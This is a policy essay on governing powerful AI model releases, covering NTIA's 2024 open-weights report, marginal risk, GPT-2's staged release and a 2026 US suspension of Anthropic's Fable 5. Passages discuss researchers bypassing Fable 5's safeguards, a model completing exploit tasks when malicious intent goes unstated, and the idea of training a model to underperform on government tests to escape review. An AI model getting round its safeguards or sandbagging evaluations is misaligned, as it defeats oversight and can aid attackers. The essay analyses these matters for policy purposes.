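Some supporters of early restriction prefer not to average benefits and harms when the harm could be severe. They appeal to the precautionary principle, which has weak and strong forms.

Under the weak form of the precautionary principle, uncertainty about a serious danger is no excuse for doing nothing about it. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, applies this idea to serious or irreversible environmental damage and calls for cost-effective measures. Both sides of the AI debate can accept the weak form because it leaves open which precaution to take, and releasing a model while monitoring it closely is also a precaution.

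In its strong form, the principle forbids an activity that might cause serious harm until its proponents show that it is safe. This would rule out the release worth 13 in the worked example, because the model has a 10 per cent chance of being harmful. Read literally, the principle could keep the flaw-finding model off the market for ever, since no amount of testing can prove that nobody will misuse it.

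Critics, notably the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, object that the strong form can forbid every option. If the official releases the model, criminals may use it to attack hospitals. If she holds it back, criminals may exploit flaws that the hospitals would have used it to fix. Nobody has shown that either choice is safe, so the principle forbids both. A supporter can avoid this result by ignoring the harm that new technology would prevent, but a hospital shutdown hurts patients just as much when the attackers used an old tool.

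Supporters can reply that the principle should apply only to irreversible harm. Delay and release often do differ in this way. A company can still release a model after a 30-day delay, but it can't recall released weights that help people make weapons. The reply goes further than Arrow and Fisher, who, as Fisher and Hanemann point out, treated irreversibility as a drawback to weigh against the benefits and accepted that an irreversible action may still be the right one.

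Irreversibility alone is still too broad a test, because a patient who dies during a 30-day delay also suffers irreversible harm. A more defensible version applies only to harm from which a whole society might not recover, such as an engineered pandemic. Even then, supporters must say how much evidence of danger they require. If an imaginable catastrophe is enough, the original objection still applies, since someone can also imagine a country suffering a disastrous attack because it held back the AI it needed for defence. The principle gives clearer guidance if it requires evidence of a specific route to disaster, such as a trial in which a model helped novices complete the hardest steps in making a virus. An official with that evidence would have a strong reason to block the release of the weights, even if the model's average benefits looked good.

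## Why did the United States choose to monitor open models in 2024?

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the US Commerce Department, made the clearest official case for monitoring AI models before restricting them. In October 2023, President Biden directed the department through Executive Order 14110 to consult the public about powerful AI models whose weights anyone can download, then report to him on their risks and benefits and recommend policy. NTIA requested comments in February 2024, received 332, and published its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) on 30 July.

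NTIA concluded that the evidence didn't show either that restrictions on publishing model weights were warranted or that they never would be. So it advised the government to monitor the risks and prepare to act on them.

### The three options

The *Policy Approaches* chapter of NTIA's report gives arguments for and against three policies. One is to restrict publication of model weights, for example by banning it for some models, controlling exports, requiring approval or making developers release in stages. Restrictions could make it harder to turn a model trained on biological data into a tool for designing weapons, and could deny rival countries a free base for their own AI. But outside researchers use published weights to study safety and bias, and investment might move to countries with looser rules. If other countries kept publishing, the danger would remain. Some commenters argued that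 the US Constitution protects the publication of weights as speech.

A rule based on a model's size could miss harm that was already happening. NTIA's definition of a powerful model covered only models with at least 10 billion parameters (weights). People were using much smaller open-weight models to make sexual images of children, and of adults who hadn't consented.

Under the second policy, the government would keep evaluating models and build the capacity to respond. It would gain time to hire experts and could write narrower rules later, while the public kept the benefits of openness. NTIA acknowledged that this would be expensive, would burden small companies and might expose trade secrets. If officials did it badly, they could spend a lot of money without reducing the risks much.

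The third policy was to leave open-weight models alone, or even promote them with subsidies. Developers would face the least regulation, and small businesses and universities would benefit. NTIA objected that officials would then learn too little about the risks to prepare for them.

NTIA recommended monitoring partly because it thought a ban would cut off the evidence needed to judge whether a ban was justified. I find this only half convincing. A ban would prevent people from learning how others adapt and use open-weight models, but it wouldn't stop anyone from testing closed models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves. NTIA considered closed models a good guide to what open-weight models would later be able to do. NTIA also wanted to keep the option of restricting future models, which has some value, but only for models whose weights nobody has published yet.

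### Marginal risk

NTIA based its analysis on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing tools already make possible. NTIA's *Background* chapter counts a risk as marginal only if it meets three conditions:

1. It is greater when the weights are public than when the developer keeps them.
2. It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from smaller AI models.
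3. It comes on top of the risk from weights that are already public.

Suppose a criminal group has a 10 per cent chance of breaking into a hospital with ordinary tools. The chance rises to 13 per cent if the group uses the flaw-finding model through its developer's website, where the developer blocks some requests, and to 15 per cent if it uses the best open-weight model already available. If publishing the flaw-finding model's weights would raise the chance to 18 per cent, the marginal risk is 3 percentage points above the existing open-weight model. Comparing the flaw-finding model only with ordinary tools would overstate the marginal risk as 8 points.

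This comparison keeps a government from restricting open-weight models more harshly than equally dangerous alternatives. NTIA added that the existence of similar models doesn't make it wise to publish an unsafe one.

Marginal risk is hard to measure. The 2025 virology trial, which compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet, tested just the second condition. Researchers mostly study models that are already public, so they learn little about what the next one will add. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes NTIA's view that even perfect forecasts of a model's performance would leave its marginal risks and benefits "extremely difficult" to quantify. NTIA also warned that the evidence for a restriction might arrive only after someone had developed or released the dangerous model, which is another example of Collingridge's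 dilemma.

### Collect, evaluate, act

The first of three steps in NTIA's *Recommendations* chapter is to collect evidence. The government should do its own research, pay for outside research, and encourage audits of some closed models, or require them where it has the authority. It should also keep a list of specific risks, including unlikely ones. Each risk should have indicators, a threshold for each indicator, and possible responses.

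| Kind of indicator | NTIA's examples |
|---|---|
| Technical | Whether a model handles images and sound as well as text; whether it can act on the world outside the computer; how often it makes things up; whether it is racially biased |
| Societal | How widely people have adopted a system; how easily someone could get the physical materials that an attack would also require |
| Early warning | What closed models can already do; how quickly open-weight models are catching up |

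As part of this step, NTIA asked the government to set criteria for which models should be tested before their developers publish the weights, and to make the results public where possible. The report therefore allowed for some early checks, and someone who wants every powerful open-weight model tested in advance can cite it as fairly as someone who opposes a ban. NTIA didn't specify what should happen to a model that did badly in testing.

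The second step is to compare the indicators with the thresholds. Officials should also measure what NTIA called the "policymaking runway", the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its arrival in an open-weight one. A restriction on weights works best if it is imposed within that time.

NTIA warned against relying on size alone to decide which models to watch. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 beat the older 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several tests, although only Llama 2 was large enough to count as powerful under the executive order. NTIA suggested also considering the computing power and data used in training, how many people use the model, and whether it can do things its developer never trained it to do.

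The third step is to act when the thresholds are crossed and the marginal risks substantially outweigh the marginal benefits. NTIA wanted the government to keep the ability to:

- forbid all public access to a model, including through its developer's own service;
- forbid publication of the weights while allowing use through a service;
- require a licence before release;
- order websites that distribute models to withhold restricted weights;
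- restrict something other than the model, such as the materials for a weapon.

NTIA thought that restricting access to models would require significant evidence of risk. It mentioned an export-control law that might authorize such restrictions but didn't examine the legal question in detail.

NTIA's *Appendix* works through an example in which a model helps someone make a weapon. The suggested response depends on how much training the person needs and how hard the materials are to get. If the model helps only people with a specialised doctorate, and the law tightly controls the materials, the response is to do nothing. If the model lets an average person make the weapon despite those controls, the response is to restrict access to models. If the model lets someone with a specialised master's degree make the weapon from materials that no law restricts, the government should consider restricting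 either the models or the materials.

NTIA offered this only as an illustration and left specialists to set the real thresholds. Even then, crossing a threshold would only require officials to consider acting, so a government could follow all three steps and take no action.

### Small additions and published weights

One objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that many small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose five companies publish weights one after another, and each new model raises the criminals' chance of breaking into the hospital by 3 percentage points, taking it from 15 to 30 per cent. An official who acts only when a release adds at least 5 points would allow all five, because she would compare each model only with the one before it. She couldn't undo the earlier releases once she noticed the total. NTIA accepted that users can also remove a published model's safeguards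 and pass on the altered version.

NTIA's defenders can reply that blocking the fifth model would prevent only the last 3 points, since the criminals would still have the fourth. If the fifth would also help hospitals a great deal, blocking it might do more harm than good. This is a good reply about the fifth model, but the official should have considered the whole series before she allowed the first. She could have set a limit in advance, such as a 20 per cent chance of a break-in, and measured every model against it.

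The thresholds for training and materials in NTIA's own example stay fixed however many models come out, so a series of small improvements would eventually cross them. But NTIA would have the government restrict access only if the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. Even after many small improvements had crossed a threshold, an official could find that the latest one, taken alone, didn't justify a restriction.

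### GPT-2

Five years earlier, OpenAI had tried releasing a model in stages and monitoring between them. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model that could continue any text it was given, but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It published the weights of a 124-million-parameter version that month, then versions with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. OpenAI could not take back weights it had published, but it could still withhold the stronger versions.

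Between release stages, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse, including in online forums, and worked with outside researchers. By November it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Readers found the full version's text only slightly more credible than the previous version's. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, but OpenAI's detection software recognised about 95 per cent of the full version's text. Two recent graduates of Brown University had published their own copy of the full model in August, so by November OpenAI had little left to gain from withholding the original.

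OpenAI's search for misuse would have missed anyone who didn't talk about it. Still, nine months gave researchers time to do real studies. Companies now allow much less time. In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai decided to delay publishing the weights of its model GLM-5.3 because it considered the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai planned to spend the two-week delay testing and strengthening its safeguards. Two weeks may be enough to fix a known weakness, but it is hardly enough to learn how people use the model.

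### Was the monitoring built?

NTIA admitted that the government couldn't yet monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively. The closest thing to a starting point was in the same 2023 executive order, which told the Commerce Department to make companies report continually on their plans to train powerful models, how they protected the weights, and the results of safety tests (Federal Register, 2023). Those tests covered whether a model helped people make biological weapons or exploit software flaws. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a law about industry's role in national defence.

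Until the department set its own definition, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations), or 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. The reports would have given officials useful early warnings about closed models. But they covered training and tests, so officials wouldn't have learned how people used the models afterwards.

The main threshold would also have missed strong open-weight models. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, one of the best open-weight models of early 2026, with about 5.8 × 10^24 operations. That is about a seventeenth of the threshold. The department could have lowered the threshold, but a Chinese company might not have reported anyway.

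In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed turning the duty into a regulation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) would have required American companies to report every quarter and answer the department's questions, according to the law firm Steptoe.

President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025 (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025), less than six months after NTIA's report. The order had been one of the two main bases for the proposed regulation, along with the Defense Production Act.

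The new administration first focused on removing obstacles. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists a January 2025 order to reduce regulatory burdens and a December 2025 order to counter state AI laws. Federal evaluation of new models depended on companies' consent. According to the consultancy EY, several leading developers agreed in May 2026 to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, access to their models before release.

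Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 added the voluntary review of up to 30 days described earlier. It also called for a classified process to decide whether the review should cover a model, based on the model's ability to attack and defend computers. This is the kind of threshold NTIA wanted, though outsiders can't check it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the review could miss important risks if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review period is too short.

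The US government does monitor some open-weight models. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2, the model before GLM-5.3, on 16 June 2026, and CAISI downloaded them and ran its own tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. The model refused most openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, but it refused none of the ten tasks in which CAISI asked for working attacks on known software flaws without stating a malicious purpose.

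This is the evidence-gathering that NTIA recommended, and CAISI completed it in about three weeks. CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with other models but did not measure the results against a threshold or recommend a response. It also tested the model only after it had been published.

### How long is the runway now?

When NTIA published its report, open-weight models were well behind closed ones. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis using the WeirdML benchmark, found that open-weight models had taken more than a year to match GPT-4. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that since January the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones, on an index that combines many tests.

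In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open models lag behind closed ones in cyber capabilities, using 70 short tasks and several simulated networks. On the short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI gives less weight to the network attacks because it has fewer of them, and the simulated networks lack the active defenders that many real ones have.

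Newer results from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* suggest a somewhat longer lag for cyber capabilities.

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models released January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
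| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

It isn't clear whether the lag is still shrinking, since AISI's cyber figures fell while Epoch AI's general figures rose slightly. Tests can also make open-weight models look closer to closed models than they are. GLM-5.2 did much worse than Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on a programming test that CAISI had built and kept out of training data, although Z.ai had claimed that its model was better than Opus 4.7. AISI also doesn't treat its estimate as a forecast. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had recorded, and open-weight developers may take longer to match them.

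Even the longer estimates leave little time for the process NTIA had in mind. NTIA's report came nine months after the 2023 executive order and only recommended how to gather more evidence. If a government began a similar study when a dangerous capability first appeared in a closed model, it could expect an open-weight model to match that capability before the study was finished. Officials would need the thresholds and legal powers ready beforehand for monitoring to lead to a restriction in time.

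The source of the best open-weight models has changed too. NTIA's examples of companies that published weights were mostly American, and an American law could have stopped them, but it couldn't stop Z.ai in Beijing. The government could order American websites to remove Z.ai's weights, and this might slow their spread, since even CAISI got its copy from Hugging Face. But determined users would find another source. The French company Mistral once published a model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single company controls.

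The official may therefore get more from the lag by using it for defence. Hospitals with early access to the strongest closed model could look for security flaws in their networks before an open-weight model gives criminals the same ability. They would also have to install fixes quickly. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users hadn't received them yet.

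## What happened when the United States restricted models in 2026?

In June 2026, the US government forced one company's newest AI models off the market three days after their release and asked another company to limit its own. Ten days before the first step, President Trump had signed an executive order under which government review of powerful models would be voluntary.

### An order that disclaimed licensing

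Trump had planned to sign a stricter order in May. The Next Web reports that the draft included a mandatory 90-day review before release. He called off the signing on 21 May, worried that the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology". The version he signed on 2 June, Executive Order 14409, cut the review to at most 30 days and let companies decline it.

Those 30 days come before a company shares its model with "other trusted partners", so the public might wait longer. Under *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the NSA decides which models qualify for review, based on classified tests of their cyber abilities. Companies that take part help the government choose the first outside users. The order also tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to such models where appropriate, so a hospital might get a flaw-finding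 model before criminals do.

The order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing applies only to the section that sets up the review. Another clause preserves every department's existing legal powers, including the Commerce Department's power to control exports. Companies also can't enforce the disclaimer in court, because the order creates no rights against the government.

### The directive on Fable 5

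On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic released it only to approved organisations that defend computer networks, much as it had done with Mythos Preview earlier in the year.

At 5:21 on Friday afternoon, Anthropic received an "is-informed letter" from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The department uses such letters to tell a single company that it needs an export licence. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic would need a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Lutnick also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026).

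Lutnick hadn't forbidden Americans to use the models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick let a list of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts their number at more than 100. Reddie (2026) notes that the permission also covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but he didn't elaborate. The Commerce Department withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

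### The limited start of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI announced its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the day Lutnick eased the controls on Mythos 5. It had already shown the model to the government. At the government's request, OpenAI first released the model to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that officials approved access customer by customer.

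Unlike Anthropic, which had received an order, OpenAI received a request. It accepted the limits as the best route to general availability, which it expected within weeks. But it said that government access decisions of this kind shouldn't become the "long-term default", because they keep the best tools from developers, businesses and the people who defend networks. According to Fortune (2026), the company was also working with the administration on a "repeatable process" for later releases.

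### What evidence did the directive rest on?

Lutnick wrote in a letter that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Such use would be a danger, but the officials' fear isn't evidence that the new models had increased it. Bloomberg, which saw the letter, reported that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

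Anthropic believes the government's evidence was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, complained that the government had presented its evidence only verbally. The statement described a demonstration in which Fable 5 found a few minor, known software flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's later account, described a slightly more serious result, in which the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw in one case.

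Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same flaws. Every model it tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

This is an argument about marginal risk. If Anthropic is right, a Chinese intelligence officer would have gained nothing from the reported method that he couldn't get from a Chinese model. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and covered only the tasks in the Amazon report. The comparison doesn't show what a well-funded intelligence service could do by building on the method.

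The government had some reason to worry that people would get past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards, so someone who got past all of them could use those abilities. Anthropic expects that people will eventually find a universal bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, although nobody had found one by the end of June.

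The Amazon report doesn't explain why the directive also covered Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards to get around. Fear of foreign intelligence services explains this better, because a foreign national at an approved organisation could have used Mythos 5 without bypassing any safeguards. Lutnick may therefore have had reasons that Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 didn't address.

Before Fable 5 launched, the US government, Britain's AISI, private testers and Anthropic's staff had spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat its safeguards, so the government had already reviewed the model informally. Either the testers had missed what Amazon's researchers found, or they had considered it unimportant and Lutnick disagreed. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies hadn't reviewed the directive and that the law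 didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). Such a review might have shown whether the government's own testers shared Lutnick's concern.

### What could use have shown, and what did the suspension show?

Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get around the safeguards. The records from 9 to 12 June would therefore have lasted through the suspension, and staff could have searched them for the reported method. Anthropic doesn't mention such a search in its account of the suspension.

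| Question | Three days of usage records | Tests without the public |
|---|---|---|
| Had anyone else used the reported method? | Probably, if staff searched for it | No |
| Could weaker models do the same things? | No | Yes |
| Would a new safeguard block the method? | No | Yes |
| Would it also block harmless requests? | Partly, by running it on past requests | Partly |
| Was a foreign intelligence service using Fable 5? | Probably not, if it hid its identity | No |
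| Had anyone suffered a break-in as a result? | Only if a victim noticed within days | No |

Anthropic said on 12 June that it knew of no bypass that had led to a harmful result. That is weak evidence after three days, since Anthropic had needed ten days just to work out the extent of GTG-1002's campaign in 2025.

During the suspension, Anthropic compared Fable 5 with other models and trained a new safeguard against the reported method. The safeguard blocks the method in more than 99 per cent of cases. Someone who could try 100 times might still get through, because if each attempt independently had a 1 per cent chance, the chance of at least one success would be

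1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63 per cent

Anthropic says that the few answers that get past the new safeguard aren't detailed enough to help an attacker, and 99 blocked attempts from one account should attract attention. The new safeguard also blocks honest users' harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

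Anthropic could have run the same comparisons and trained the same safeguard without taking Fable 5 away from its users, and it would have collected new usage data meanwhile. The suspension did prevent anyone from using the method until Anthropic had blocked it, which would have mattered a great deal if the method had been as dangerous as the government feared. The suspension also gave Anthropic a strong reason to work fast.

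Both sides of the debate can cite this episode as evidence. Supporters of observing models in use can point out that outsiders found a possible problem after release, and that nobody could use the model within hours of the directive. That is roughly how observing first should work for a model on a company's own computers. Supporters of approval before release can answer that the public shouldn't have had access until testers had found the problem. But the testers had already had weeks with Fable 5, so a longer review would have helped only if they had used the extra time to look for something different.

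### A framework that outsiders can't read

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary review. On 3 August, a White House official said the agencies had met the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials went over the design with companies the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would receive the details.

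By September, a coalition from the left and right was asking the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview. A small developer would therefore have to guess at rules its larger competitors have read.

The framework was still secret on 13 October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists basic facts that outsiders didn't know, such as which models the framework covers and whether participating companies may still share their models with foreign governments. The sharing question matters to Britain, whose AISI had helped test Fable 5. News reports from November and early December don't mention the framework being published. On 3 December, officials met the companies that had signed a separate voluntary accord in September. CNA's *US administration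 officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the meeting set dates for the accord's internal controls and outside audits.

The government has a reasonable case for keeping part of the framework secret. If the NSA published its test questions, a developer could train a model to do badly on them and so avoid review, and attackers would learn which abilities worry the government most. But the government could publish who makes each decision, how long they have, what kind of evidence they need and how a company can object, without helping attackers.

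Companies that take part also have secrets to protect. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems storing sensitive details of many models could become a target, and that participants may face probing questions about how they designed and trained their models.

### Does voluntary review work as licensing?

Some people argue that the review isn't voluntary in practice. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warned in June that companies could come to feel obliged to accept the review's time periods and approved partners. After the Fable 5 directive and the limits on Sol, Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) went further and called the result "de facto involuntary licensing". Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) raises a related worry that the secret thresholds could act as a gate that companies can't challenge in public.

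The government used export-control law against Fable 5 rather than the order, and could have done so without creating the review. But the review becomes harder to refuse once companies know that the Commerce Department can remove a model from the market in an afternoon. After the suspension, Anthropic promised to expand the government's early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and to provide staff and computing power for government testing. These promises are voluntary, though Anthropic made them while it needed the government to let its models return.

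The strongest evidence against the charge would be a case in which a company declined the review, released a powerful model anyway and suffered no consequences. OpenAI's case doesn't provide that evidence, because the company agreed to the government's request.

"Licensing" may be too generous a word for what happened in June, because applicants for a licence usually know the rules and when to expect an answer. Anthropic had to apply for permission "until further notice", under an unpublished standard.

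### Should the government approve models first?

Some officials had compared reviewing AI models to approving drugs, which companies can't sell until they satisfy a regulator. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who introduced the American AI Security Act, argues that officials must look at powerful models "before they're deployed". According to MeriTalk, he said in November that private testing organisations are useful but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review.

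The clearances are a good reason to involve the government. If the NSA knows what a foreign intelligence service is trying to do, it can test for that, and a private company can't. Gottheimer's bill would also give companies a deadline, which the June directive didn't. But the experience with Fable 5 suggests that a review before release won't be final, since someone may find a problem three days later. The bill requires a second review only after a substantial modification, so officials would still need a fair procedure for when they learn something new about a model that hasn't changed.

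Anthropic also thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided Congress sets up a process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. But it objected to the standard it thought Lutnick had applied. It argued that if one narrow way around the safeguards were enough to recall a model, developers would have to stop nearly all new releases.

This is plausible if Lutnick really did apply that standard. Suppose 5,000 skilled people test a model, and each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding some narrow bypass. The chance that none of them finds one is

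0.999^5,000 ≈ 0.7 per cent

A popular model would therefore almost always fail. But Lutnick may have applied a narrower standard, such as forbidding any bypass of the safeguards on a model that is unusually good at attacking computers, which would have affected only a few companies. The department also lifted the controls even though the new safeguard still let a small fraction of attempts through, so by then it evidently didn't require the safeguard to be perfect.

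Opponents of prior approval, including analysts at the American Enterprise Institute and the Center for Data Innovation, can fairly cite the summer as a warning. In less than a month, the government restricted two leading companies and gave neither a public standard to meet. Supporters can answer that these were emergency measures by a government without a proper approval process, and that a law with deadlines would have avoided much of the confusion. I think the supporters have the stronger argument here, but it doesn't show that approval is worthwhile for most models.

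### Leverage over companies

A government that can withdraw a product without giving public reasons can use that power to punish a company or extract favours. Anthropic had already quarrelled with the administration earlier in 2026, when the Defense Department labelled it a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Bove, citing Politico, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also resisted requests to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily.

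The timing made Anthropic vulnerable because it had just filed to go public, and few investors want to buy shares in a company whose main product the government might switch off again. Investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May.

None of this shows that Lutnick wanted to punish Anthropic. The government also limited OpenAI's model two weeks later, which suggests a wider concern about AI's cyber abilities. Anthropic may have received an order because it had turned down a request, whereas OpenAI agreed to one. The same facts are also consistent with the administration treating cooperative companies more gently. If the government published its criteria, outsiders could check whether it had applied the same standard to both companies.

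An independent testing body could also reassure people that a decision rested on evidence. CAISI is the obvious candidate, but Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that politicians could alter or suppress the findings, while others think closer ties to the president might bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, but more influence would do little for public trust if nobody outside the government could read the results.

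### Speech and the limits of export law

American courts haven't settled how far the constitutional protection of free speech covers AI models. It probably covers much of what people write with a model's help, but it's less clear that it covers the model's weights. Even if the protection applies, a government may sometimes require approval in advance. The Supreme Court set conditions for this in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship. The censor must decide within a short fixed period, a court must be able to review a ban quickly, and the censor must prove that the ban is justified.

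Lutnick's letter would be hard to defend under those conditions because it set no end date and left Anthropic to apply for permission. The government could reply that export controls, unlike film censorship, deal with foreign access to dangerous technology, and that Anthropic chose to cut off Americans. The second argument is weak because Anthropic had no practical way to obey the order while keeping its American customers.

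It is also unclear what Congress has authorised. The Commerce Department fairly often sends is-informed letters about chips bound for China, according to Just Security. But Fable 5's weights stayed under Anthropic's control, and foreign users received only the model's answers. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog raises the question of whether the company has exported anything in such a case. If it has, the department could claim power over almost any online AI service with foreign customers. American courts expect Congress to clearly authorise any agency power of great economic or political importance, so a judge might doubt that an export law goes that far.

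The Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) wrote to Lutnick on 18 June about this "significant new application" of export controls and what it might mean for other AI developers. Because Anthropic obeyed the directive and the department withdrew it after 18 days, the next company to receive such a letter will face the same legal uncertainty.

### What the secrecy cost

No one knows whether suspending Fable 5 between 12 June and 1 July prevented any serious break-ins. Its record since then doesn't show what would have happened without the suspension, because Fable 5 came back with the new safeguard.

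Customers lost both models on a Friday evening without warning, including some who were using Mythos 5 to protect computer networks. Axios reports that the loss also weakened American allies' cyber capabilities. If a hospital had been halfway through checking its systems, it would have had to finish with a weaker model or wait.

The government could have protected people from the same danger with less disruption by publishing its criteria in advance. Anthropic would have known what to fix, and could perhaps have fixed it before the launch. OpenAI would have known whether Sol was likely to face the same treatment. Hospitals could have planned for losing access. The restriction was easy to reverse, which Collingridge would have counted in its favour, but only Lutnick knew what would persuade him to reverse it.

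Anthropic has since begun drafting a common scale for the severity of bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Their proposal has four criteria:

1. how far the bypass takes a user beyond what other tools can do;
2. how many kinds of attack it works for;
3. how little effort someone needs to turn it into a real attack;
4. how easily someone could find or obtain it.

On Anthropic's account, the method in the Amazon report would score low on the first two, because weaker models could do the same things and the method unlocked only routine defensive work. With such a scale, Lutnick could have explained which of those judgements he rejected. But the companies writing the scale are the ones that would have to withdraw their models, and they haven't proposed a score at which a government should step in.

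## What do medicines and cars show about approval and monitoring?

Some officials compare reviewing AI models to approving drugs. A company can't sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and the FDA continues to monitor it afterwards. Car makers don't need approval before they sell a car. They certify that their own cars meet the federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) looks for defects once people are driving them and can order a recall. Both systems have run for more than half a century.

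### Why trials miss rare and slow harms

Before approval, a company tests a medicine on volunteers. Most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. Suppose a medicine causes liver failure in 1 of every 2,000 people who take it. If 1,000 people take it in a trial, there is about a 61 per cent chance that none of them will develop liver failure. The same arithmetic applies to rare misuse in a sample of sessions. If a million people take the medicine after approval, about 500 will develop liver failure.

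A more common harm can escape notice if it looks like an ordinary illness. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 patients would have had a heart attack anyway, and the medicine raises this to 12. In a trial that gives 500 patients the medicine and 500 a placebo, we would expect six heart attacks in the first group and five in the second, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A harm that takes two years to develop won't appear in a six-month trial of any size.

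Later patients also differ from the volunteers. *A Data-Driven Reference Standard for Adverse Drug Reaction (RS-ADR) Signal Assessment* points out that they have other illnesses, take other medicines at the same time and skip doses. And doctors prescribe medicines for conditions the FDA never considered.

### What the FDA learned after approval

Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration*, followed all 222 new medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010. They counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a medicine's label) and FDA safety communications as safety events. By February 2017, 71 of the medicines, or 32 per cent, had had at least one such event. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years, and a quarter of first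 events came more than 6 years after approval.

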